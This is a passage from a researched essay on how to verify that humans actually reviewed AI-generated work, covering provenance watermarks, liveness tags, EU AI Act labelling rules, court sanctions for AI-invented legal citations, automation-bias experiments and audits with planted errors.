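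Missing labels are therefore weak evidence that a person made something. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) draws this conclusion from the same audit and notes that LinkedIn displays the Content Credentials it finds. Wrong labels can be hard to remove. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their human-made work had been labelled as AI.

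Platforms may remove the records unintentionally, since they often resize or compress uploads, which changes the data that the hash covers. C2PA's solution is to keep a copy of the record elsewhere and link the content to it with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark hides an identifier in the picture or sound, while the fingerprint is a description of the content that software can match against near-copies.

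Young and colleagues examined the limits of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. Signed records reveal tampering, but they are less trustworthy when they come from offline devices such as conventional cameras. Watermarks can lead a reader back to a lost record, but attackers may learn how to defeat them if anyone can use the detector. Fingerprints are expensive to use on a large scale and can't provide high confidence, although they help investigators who examine individual files by hand. Young and colleagues favour combining a signed record with a watermark that leads back to it.

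Provenance signals are also open to "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. A newspaper's real photograph could then lose credibility because of a false sign of AI. Combining methods makes these attacks harder, but the high confidence sought covers only a file's origin and edits, not whether anybody checked the content.

Text is harder to protect than pictures, and much professional work is text. Rewording a passage can remove its watermark, and watermarks are hard to detect in short passages. A signed record can stay with a PDF, but it is lost when someone copies a few paragraphs into an email.

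### Proof that a person was there

Some tools try to record human presence instead of a file's history. In *A-Tag*, Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026) describe a system from their company, Aerendir Mobile, that ties a file to the presence of a living person. An ordinary digital signature can't do this, because software can use a stored key when the key's owner is absent.

A-Tag runs on a phone or similar device. It hashes the file, then uses the device's motion sensors to look for the tiny, irregular movements that human muscles produce. If the check succeeds, a protected chip signs the hash. Anyone with the file and its tag can verify the signature, and a public log helps them confirm that the key is registered and has not been revoked.

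In earlier work on the detection method, the liveness check wrongly accepted about nine of 61,000 attempts on Android (about 0.015%) and none of 40,000 on iOS. The guarantee also holds only if attackers can't alter the app or feed false readings directly into it.

Gharib and colleagues call this "human-in-the-loop tagging", a term that could easily mislead someone who knows "human in the loop" from discussions of AI oversight. But they state explicitly that a tag does not show whether the user reviewed or understood the file, whether a human created it, who the user was, or when the tagging took place.

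Their version of A-Tag allows up to ten tags a minute. One person with a phone could tag 600 forty-page reports in an hour without opening any of them. Each would get the same kind of tag as a report that someone had examined for 80 minutes.

The earlier condition for honest signing, pF ≥ r (an expected penalty at least equal to the cost of a review), shows why this adds so little. Suppose the signer also has to prove that they were present, and let w be what it costs a dishonest signer to be there without doing the review. Honesty now pays when

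pF ≥ r − w.

A tag that takes six seconds makes w almost zero, so the condition hardly changes. A-Tag might make matters worse if it replaced a named signature, because a signer nobody can identify has little to lose.

Longer presence would be better evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that the review costs $200 and that sitting in front of the document for the same length of time would cost a dishonest signer $150. Skipping the review then saves only $50. With a 2% chance of exposure, a $2,500 penalty would be enough to deter this, compared with $10,000 when no presence is required. The benefit of requiring presence shrinks if the signer can answer emails in the meantime, and making sure that they stayed would require continuous monitoring.

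### Logs of how people write

Writing-process logs can cover this longer period. They record some combination of keystrokes, pastes, deletions and pauses, and some let a reader replay the document being written. A teacher might use one to see whether a student wrote an essay over three evenings or pasted it in all at once. But a student can type out a model's answer, and software can imitate human typing.

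The logs contain less evidence of review because reading leaves few traces. For example, some maintainers merge code without comment, and someone who marks up a printed copy of the report may leave no log.

Editing time was a useful clue on Freelancer.com, where employers couldn't see it and freelancers had no reason to inflate it. If employers started to reward long editing times, freelancers could leave their drafts open.

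Logs seem more useful for disproving a review than for confirming one. If a reviewer opened a forty-page report and marked it "human_validated" ninety seconds later, they almost certainly hadn't read it. An auditor could easily search thousands of logs for such cases, so careless signers would be more likely to be caught. Reviewers who knew about the search would learn to wait before signing, but false claims would at least take longer to make. The auditor would need trustworthy timestamps, and honest reviewers would have to accept closer surveillance of their work.

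### Credentials for being a person

Personhood credentials are meant to show that an online account belongs to a real person. An issuer first checks the applicant, for example by examining an identity document or a biometric feature such as the iris. The person can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a credential, without revealing their name. If each person can get only one credential, the website can also limit everyone to a single account.

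Such a credential is even further from evidence of review than an A-Tag. It shows that the account holder was a real person when the issuer checked them, but they may since have given an AI agent access to the account. The agent could then approve a thousand documents that the account holder hasn't seen.

Personhood credentials could help less directly, by making penalties harder to escape. If each person could have only one account, someone on the Ghostty project's public list of people who submit bad AI contributions couldn't get around the list by opening another account. A ban would then matter to them, and maintainers would have more reason to believe a newcomer who claimed to have tested their code.

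This benefit partly conflicts with privacy. A credential system can give each person a different pseudonym on every site to prevent websites from tracking them. A project could still ban someone permanently, but other projects couldn't use a shared list to recognise them. People might also sell or lend their credentials, though the lender would risk being banned for what the borrower did.

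## Laws, court sanctions and certificates of human review

An open-source project can at most ban someone who lies about checking their code. Regulators can fine a publisher millions of euros, and courts can sanction the lawyer who signed a filing. Penalties this severe could make a statement of review believable even though it takes a second to type, provided someone identifies the false ones.

In the EU, human review now also has a specific legal effect. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text must label it as artificial if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can leave out the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (A separate exception covers uses that the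 law authorises for fighting crime.)

In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), public interest covers politics, health, consumer safety and most economic, scientific or cultural developments that people might debate. Examples include a weather service's storm warning and investor information on a listed company's website. Advice to a single client doesn't count as published, so the Act wouldn't require the consultancy to label its forty-page report for the purchasing manager. The KPMG and PwC reports with invented sources were public, and similar reports would probably need a label if AI wrote part of the text and nobody properly reviewed it.

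### What counts as review

The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. It must include at least fact-checking. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance and uses it. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't qualify.

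Suppose a local newspaper uses a model to summarise its reporter's article about a town council that has postponed building a school. An editor who has followed the council for years compares the summary with the article and the council's minutes, corrects the cost of the school, and approves the text. The summary needs no label because the editor has reviewed it and the newspaper's publisher, whose contact details are on the website, is legally responsible for it.

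The newspaper loses the exception if AI makes any substantive change after sign-off, for example if a model shortens the approved summary for the homepage and turns "postponed" into "cancelled". It would then have to label the new version or, presumably, have the editor review it again.

The guidelines give an example that fails the test, in which one AI system writes the articles, another reviews and edits them, and a human editor checks only the grammar before publication. The second system might catch more factual errors than a tired editor would, but the articles still need a label because no human examined their substance.

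Other examples require less than the definition does. AI-generated public safety warnings qualify if a public official approves them and the relevant agency is responsible, with no mention of fact-checking by the official. The Commission presents academic peer review as a model of human review, but reviews that referees leave to AI would fail its test.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Some official wording is also loose. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) defines the text that needs a label as text without human review or editorial control and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this definition would exempt unreviewed AI text if a publisher took responsibility for it. A sentence in the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations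 under Article 50 of the AI Act*, exempts reviewed text without mentioning responsibility. The Act requires both review and responsibility for the exemption, and the guidelines confirm this, so these are probably drafting slips, but a publisher might still quote them to justify omitting a label.

### Records of review

Independent experts drafted the Code, which gives organisations a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories without established editorial procedures must have a policy on human review or editorial control. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the measures and staff devoted to review. These signatories don't have to document the review of individual texts. Media companies that follow editorial standards under media law can rely on their existing procedures.

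An earlier version, the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025), would also have required the date of review and approval, and a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address. With these details, an authority could have compared the approved text with the published one to find changes that AI made after sign-off, or noticed an editor who approved a thousand articles in one day.

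The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists saw such records as a threat to press freedom. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), they argued that making documentation a condition of the exception would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. They added that press law already makes someone responsible for what a newspaper prints, and they wanted authorities to presume that media outlets with this legal responsibility also exercise editorial control.

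The unions have a good argument about newspapers, because a government that dislikes a paper could use an inquiry into AI labels to ask who approved a story and when. But the final Code dropped the date and version for everyone, including marketing agencies and companies that publish sustainability reports, which have a weaker claim to that protection. The Code could have kept both details for them and left newsrooms to their existing procedures.

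The lost records would have been only modest evidence of review, because a publisher can fill in a date without reading anything, and a date doesn't show how thorough the review was. The records would mainly have helped expose crude rubber-stamping, as writing logs can.

### What a missing label means

Readers see the label or its absence, and neither tells them reliably whether anyone checked the text.

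| How the text came about | Does Article 50(4) require a label? |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it without AI, and nobody else read it | No |
| AI wrote it, an expert checked the substance, and a publisher is responsible | No |
| AI wrote it, and a person corrected only the grammar | Yes |
| AI wrote it and an expert checked it, but nobody holds editorial responsibility | Yes |
| AI wrote it, and the publisher released it before 2 August 2026 | No |
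| AI wrote it as private advice for one client | No |

An unlabelled article on public health may therefore be a doctor's own work or AI text that a doctor checked. It may also be a blogger's unchecked opinion, since the Act doesn't require anyone to review human writing, or unreviewed AI text from a publisher that broke the rule. If every publisher complied, readers could at least assume that new public-interest text without a label was not unreviewed AI output, but they can't tell how many publishers comply.

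The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026) sets out a plan to study how newsrooms apply the rule. Starting in Hungary, Romania and Germany, the researchers will compare what outlets publish about AI and editorial control with what newsrooms tell them in a survey and interviews. One question is whether the reviewer can reject or substantially rewrite a text. The researchers won't use AI detectors, and they state that nobody can establish from outside whether an organisation complies. They also warn against treating a label as an admission of weak oversight, since some outlets label generously as a matter of policy.

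The label also doesn't describe any checking that took place. The EU's free icons distinguish "AI generated" from "AI modified", and the Code presents disclosure as information about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness, so a careful publisher that labels every AI-assisted article gets the same icon as a content farm.

Article 50 also requires AI providers to mark their output in a form that software can detect, with an exception for standard editing. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that the watermark from Anthropic's Claude also flags text that the model only proofread. An article that AI wrote in full can appear without a visible label if it qualifies for the review exception. A reader who finds a watermark in an unlabelled article can therefore tell that a model processed the text, but not whether it wrote the article or only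 proofread it.

It would be clearer to describe the writing and the checking separately. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) does this with a scale for review alone:

- **E0:** someone accepted the text without review.
- **E1:** only automated tools checked it.
- **E2:** a human reviewed selected parts or aspects.
- **E3:** a human reviewed all of it.
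- **E4:** it went through structured validation, such as review by a subject expert or independent checking of its claims.

The newspaper's summary could carry the label "AI-generated, E4", which would give readers far more information than no label. The publisher would still be assigning the level itself, and could type E4 as easily as E1, but the higher levels are specific enough for an investigator to test. Even E3 would not necessarily satisfy the Commission, which also wants the reviewer to know the subject and check the facts.

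### Whether the exception rewards rubber-stamping

The main worry about the review exception is that a publisher that expects the label to put readers off has a reason to get someone to merely click "approve". *Flow-by-Flow* argues that nobody can enforce a duty to disclose AI use without a reliable way to verify the disclosure, and that when review is merely nominal, the errors it misses harm third parties. Under the exception, authorities have to establish whether a person examined the text as well as whether AI produced it.

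Scrapping the exception, however, would require every publisher that used AI to generate or manipulate public-interest text to label it, even after a careful review. Publishers would then have one less reason to pay for review. The exception rewards both real and pretended review, and the balance between the two depends on how often authorities can tell them apart.

The choice also differs from the earlier one between reviewing and lying, where honesty paid if the expected penalty was at least the cost of a review (pF ≥ r). Here a publisher can skip the review honestly by adding a label. Let d be the income it expects to lose by doing so. Obeying the rule then pays when

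pF ≥ the smaller of r and d.

If a review costs €50 and a label loses €5 in advertising, an expected penalty of €5 is enough to make the publisher honest, but the publisher will add the label instead of having the article reviewed. The rule leads to reviews only when they cost less than the label, which depends partly on how readers respond to labels.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A website with a turnover of €500,000 faces a fine of at most €15,000. Suppose it publishes 2,000 AI articles a year and labelling them would reduce its income by €10 per article. Leaving the labels off would save it €20,000 a year, which is more than one maximum fine, although authorities could impose several. A publisher with a turnover of €1 billion faces a fine of up to €30 million, which is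 large enough to justify spending a lot on editing.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. But readers who can't see the review are most likely to complain about glaring errors, so AI text without obvious errors will attract little attention even if nobody examined it. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how authorities interpret and assess compliance in practice.

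Rubber-stamping therefore seems a serious risk, mainly because enforcement is weak. The Commission's definition is about as demanding as it could reasonably be. Large publishers have money and reputations to protect, and people they defame may be able to sue whether or not the article carries a label. A small site with no reputation has little reason to review anything, and it can claim the exception if an authority asks about a missing label.

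### A lawyer's signature

Long before AI, lawyers vouched for documents that other people had drafted. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing made for a represented client. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. The signature attests to this, and a judge can punish a lawyer who signs carelessly.

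*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, became the best-known example of lawyers filing AI output without checking it. One lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, several of which didn't exist. The airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find them, but the passenger's lawyers at first stood by the invented decisions. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

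In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in 2025, a lawyer wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT improve them, and ran the result through other AI tools to check for errors. He didn't read the final text before filing it. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The case combines the two failures in the Commission's guidelines, since AI changed the substance after the human's work was done and only other AI systems checked it. The court fined him $10,000. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because its lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the fabricated citations.

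Judges have gone beyond fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 federal case in Alabama, one lawyer added citations invented by ChatGPT to motions, and colleagues whose names were on the motions failed to check the citations. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which regulates the profession. Removal and referral can cost a lawyer much more than $5,000, especially if clients hear about it.

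### Why invented citations come to light

A citation is unusually easy to check. It gives a court, a date and a page, so anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or two whether the case exists, with little room for argument. Opposing lawyers have a professional reason to check, since exposing an invented case damages the other side. Judges and their clerks may also want to read the decision. *Noland* shows that opposing lawyers can still miss an invented citation, but it stays in the public record, where someone else can find it later.

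Most careless legal work is harder to expose. A lawyer might cite a real case after reading only a model's summary of it, or overlook a decision that would have won the argument. Another lawyer could spend hours checking the work, and the two might still disagree about what a diligent lawyer would have found. Losing doesn't prove the lawyer was careless, because the case may have been weak, and nobody has much reason to investigate after a win.

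Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes an hour and costs $300. A $5,000 penalty deters a lawyer from skipping the check if the chance of exposure is at least 6%, and a brief full of invented cases seems likely enough to be exposed. Reading each case properly might take ten hours and cost $3,000. The same penalty would then deter skipping only if the chance of exposure were at least 60%, but shallow reading is much less likely to be exposed than invented cases are.

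Invented citations may also become less useful as a clue that nobody read the cases. A research tool that takes cases directly from a database can avoid inventing them but still misdescribe what they decided. If courts ran every filing through software that looks up its citations to catch invented ones, lawyers would soon run the same software before filing. A clean list of citations would then be evidence that someone had used the software, but not that anyone had read the cases.

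### Whether sanctions and certificates deter

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly false citations. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer such cases to cite. That is a fair reason to try harsher penalties but weak evidence that the earlier ones had no effect. Over the same period, more lawyers started using AI, and judges and opponents learned what to look for. Either change could increase the number of exposed cases even if each lawyer became more careful. A better test would randomly sample filings from before and after a well-publicised sanction, look up every citation, and compare the share of AI-assisted filings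 that contained invented citations. This would be difficult because researchers would have to know which lawyers used AI.

Some courts have asked for an explicit certificate as well as a signature. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human would check the AI's language against print sources or traditional legal databases. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule later that year. It dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected, and reminded them that existing rules already required them to check their filings.

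The objection has some force, because a lawyer who would sign a brief unread would probably sign a certificate unread too. But Starr's certificate was more precise than an ordinary signature, since it specified who had to do the checking and what they had to check against. A lawyer who had signed it couldn't plausibly claim to have thought ChatGPT was a search engine, as one of the lawyers in *Mata* did. The certificate may therefore mainly warn people who don't know the risk, and it also makes deliberate lies easier to punish.

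The certification rule wrongly treats human drafting as safe. A lawyer who certifies that no AI was involved promises no additional check, although people also misread cases and copy citations without opening the sources. Article 50(4) has the same weakness. Both rules respond to a new source of errors, but a reader who wants checked work would want it checked whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

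### Voluntary marks and who checks them

Organisations can also sign the EU's Code voluntarily. About 190 had done so by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026), and the Commission's list now shows 192 signatories for the section on labels and human review. They include Lufthansa, the European Court of Auditors and a few news sites, such as Lithuania's Delfi. National authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine. Organisations that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

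A signature on the Code is therefore weak evidence about any particular article. Signatories commit to having a review policy and a responsible person, and an authority can ask to see the policy. Garina notes that signing doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act. Signing also brings some relief from scrutiny, which could attract careless organisations as well as careful ones.

Other marks describe who wrote the text. Since 2025 the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, has let authors register books as "Human Authored". Authors attest that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor uses of AI such as spelling and grammar checks, and sign a licence to use the Guild's trademark. Readers can look up registered books in a public database. The scheme relies on the author's word, but the licence gives the Guild grounds to act against someone who lied. The Guild would first have to discover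 the lie, and AI detectors make too many errors to settle a dispute alone. The mark also doesn't show that anyone checked the book's contents.

A draft attribute for web pages would let publishers declare how far AI was involved in their content. The value "ai-assisted" asserts that a human reviewed the result. Publishers would add it to a page's code themselves or set up a template that adds it to every page automatically. Browsers can read the value but can't verify that the review took place.

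Such a mark could still help investigators because software can read it. A regulator or researcher could collect thousands of pages marked as human-reviewed and check a sample for errors that a competent reviewer should have caught. The publishers with the worst results would then have to explain what their reviewers had done.

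## Experiments on people who check AI output and readers who rely on them

Honest reviewers miss errors, so an error on a page marked as human-reviewed doesn't prove that the publisher lied. Reviewers may miss more when an AI system has already suggested an answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes using terms from earlier research. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag.

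### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product that was wrong this often might not stay in use for long.

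Expertise also made only a modest difference in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with online crowd workers on teaching decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions did better on the same questions.

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still improve physicians' overall accuracy. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 written questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

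Most of this gain was possible because the AI was usually right when it and the physician disagreed. In 171 cases the AI was right and the physician's first answer was wrong, and the physician switched to the AI's answer in 64% of them. In 48 cases the physician was right and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the correct answer in 65% of them. These physicians were fairly good at telling good advice from bad, but they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of those 48 cases.

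Physicians gave up correct answers more often when they thought the AI's citations supported its wrong one. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer. The numbers are small, and the sources that seemed supportive were not assigned at random, so some of these questions may have been harder.

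In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. Time pressure didn't make them accept wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

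Training does not seem to solve the problem. *NEJM Clinician* summarises *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received accurate suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. According to *NEJM Clinician*, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

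A warning attached to each answer may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

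The traffic light shows reviewers where to look harder, which is useful when they have little time. But AI also produces the traffic light, so if all three models missed the same error, a green light could make the reviewer less careful where the error is.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone. A page number that leads readers to the relevant sentence should therefore help more than a long, plausible explanation.

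### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common recommendation is that reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, built this step into a document-review tool, which hides the AI's assessment until the reviewer completes their own. They didn't test whether this improved the reviews.

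*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly, with 70 US clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of a case before giving their own. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, and then saw the AI's analysis. Both groups also received a summary of where the clinician and the AI agreed or disagreed.

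Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

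This is weak evidence against having clinicians judge first, because the second group's AI had received the clinician's answers and tended to repeat them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A better procedure would have the AI analyse the case without seeing the clinician's answers, then compare the two.

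Recording a first judgement is also useful to outsiders, whether or not it improves accuracy. Chanda and colleagues could count the spoiled answers only because every physician had committed to an answer beforehand. If a firm kept such records, an auditor could see whether its reviewers ever disagreed with the AI and which was right. A reviewer could get the first answer from another model, so the record would be stronger evidence if the firm supervised that step.

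The AI alone averaged 87% in Everett and colleagues' trial, slightly above either group of clinicians, though the difference was not significant. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. A doctor's check may therefore do little to improve the diagnosis in tasks like these, though a patient may still want a doctor to be responsible for the decision. These trials used written cases or stored images, so they don't measure what a doctor learns by examining a patient.

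### Code reviewers who follow the AI's comments

Automation bias includes both accepting an AI's wrong suggestions and overlooking what it left out. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) shows how the second can happen. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete list themselves, but the developers who received it believed an AI had written it.

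Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those given GPT-4's review found the same share, although the review already contained 42% of the problems on average. They mostly kept GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, so they added few of the planted problems it had missed. They reported more problems in total than developers working alone, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Developers with the complete list usually reported everything on it.

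AI didn't save the reviewers time either. The average review took 42 minutes without help, 56 with GPT-4 and 57 with the complete list, though the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its 42% is out of date. Reviewers may still tend to look where the AI points, which would matter most for the problems that better models still miss.

Labelling code as AI-generated can make reviewers spend longer on it without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated, with the label shown to some participants and not to others. Participants spent more time looking at labelled passages, up to 60% more for complex code. But their eye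 movements, which tend to get shorter when people read in detail, hardly changed in length. The experiment didn't measure whether participants found more faults, so the extra time is poor evidence of a better review.

These trials cover doctors, tutors and developers. Lawyers and public officials may behave differently, because they often work with disputed standards and may not learn for years that a decision was wrong.

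### Planted weapons at the airport

The experiments could measure how well people checked AI output because the researchers knew where the errors were. An employer or auditor can do the same by seeding the output with errors. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, because real weapons are so rare that a screener who approved every bag would almost always be right. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener is told straight afterwards that the threat was fake.

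*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to take further training and pass a test before they resume work, even if no real weapon got through.

Planted targets can also improve the search itself. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. When only 10% of the displays contained a T, adding 50 more displays with planted targets and feedback helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare.

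But when students looked for both T and O, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew their eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the display. If an auditor plants only invented citations, reviewers may therefore get better at finding those but still overlook real cases that the author has misdescribed.

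Becker and colleagues also list several remedies that failed in earlier studies. Showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at did not make their search more thorough. Forcing them to wait before answering did not eliminate the problem with rare targets. These results are discouraging for systems that use time or presence as evidence of careful work.

Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that appeared to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners could score well on the unrealistic images by learning to recognise them as tests. A reviewer might likewise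 notice that a planted sentence doesn't match the style of the rest of a report. Somebody also has to remove every planted error from a document before publication.

### When AI finds the planted errors

Suppose an auditor plants five errors in the consultancy's forty-page report and passes reviewers who find at least four. A careful reader has an 80% chance of catching each error, independently of the others. The chance of passing is then

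5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.74.

The first term is the chance of finding exactly four errors, and the second is the chance of finding all five. For a skimmer, the same calculation gives very different results with and without AI.

| Illustrative reviewer | Chance of catching each error | Chance of finding at least four of five |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reader without AI | 80% | 74% |
| Skimmer without AI | 20% | 0.7% |
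| Skimmer who submits an AI's findings | 90% | 92% |
| Careful reader who adds the AI's findings to their own | 98% | 99.6% |

Without AI, the test separates the two groups well. If half of all reviewers are careful, a pass raises the auditor's confidence that a reviewer was careful from 50% to 99%. However, 26% of careful readers fail. If the auditor lowered the pass mark to three, 94% of careful readers would pass, along with 6% of skimmers.

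If skimmers start using AI and careful readers don't, a pass at the original mark lowers the auditor's confidence to 45%, because skimmers now pass more often than people who read the report. If both groups use AI, a pass raises confidence only to 52%. A pass still shows that someone or something found the errors, but it is only weak evidence that a human looked. For example, the developers who received a complete list of planted problems reported nearly all of them, whether or not they would have found any alone.

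This may be no loss to a purchasing manager who only wants a correct report, because a skimmer with a good AI finds more of the planted errors than a careful reader without one. But the AI may not be as good at finding the report's real errors, which are the ones that matter to the manager.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions with one planted bug each. Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run. When the bugs depended on specialist knowledge that wasn't in the code, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In one case, the AI reviewer objected to something else in all five runs and called the faulty calculation correct. The samples were tiny, but the results show how an AI could catch 90% of an auditor's planted errors and still miss most of the errors that matter to a client.

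The problem is worse if the same AI has already checked the draft. Any errors it can detect are probably gone, so the remaining ones are mostly errors it can't detect. It would still look reliable in a test because it would catch newly planted errors. An auditor could first test candidate errors on several current models and plant only the ones they miss. Someone who skimmed the draft and relied on AI would then fail the test. The auditor would have to repeat this as models improved, and might end up with errors so obscure that careful people missed them too.

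The loss also matters when someone needs a human to do the examination, as do the prisoner with a petition and a publisher that relies on the EU's exception for human-reviewed text. A firm that pays for independent human judgements, for instance to label data, doesn't get them if its workers submit a model's answers. In these cases, the auditor would have to test people under supervision and without AI, which shows what they can do but not what they do unsupervised.

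### Students and a named checker

Readers of a finished work usually see a label, and experiments can test how they respond to it. They don't see the planted errors or the reviewer's score.

The October 2026 study *Verified, not generated* comes closest to testing a real review. In one half of a first-year economics course at a UK university, students received AI-generated podcasts, question-and-answer sheets and study guides. A graduate teaching assistant had compared these materials with the course documents and regenerated sections that were vague or didn't fit the course. The materials were labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". The other half of the course had none, and neither half had any the year before. The course had 85 students each year.

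The average mark in the half with the materials rose by only 0.73 points out of 50 from the previous year, while the average in the other half fell by 1.61, giving a relative gain of 2.34 points. The share of marks below 60% fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the other half. Students may simply have moved revision time towards the topics with new materials. The relative gain in the average mark was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the five lowest-scoring students from the earlier year, though the result at the 60% boundary held up.

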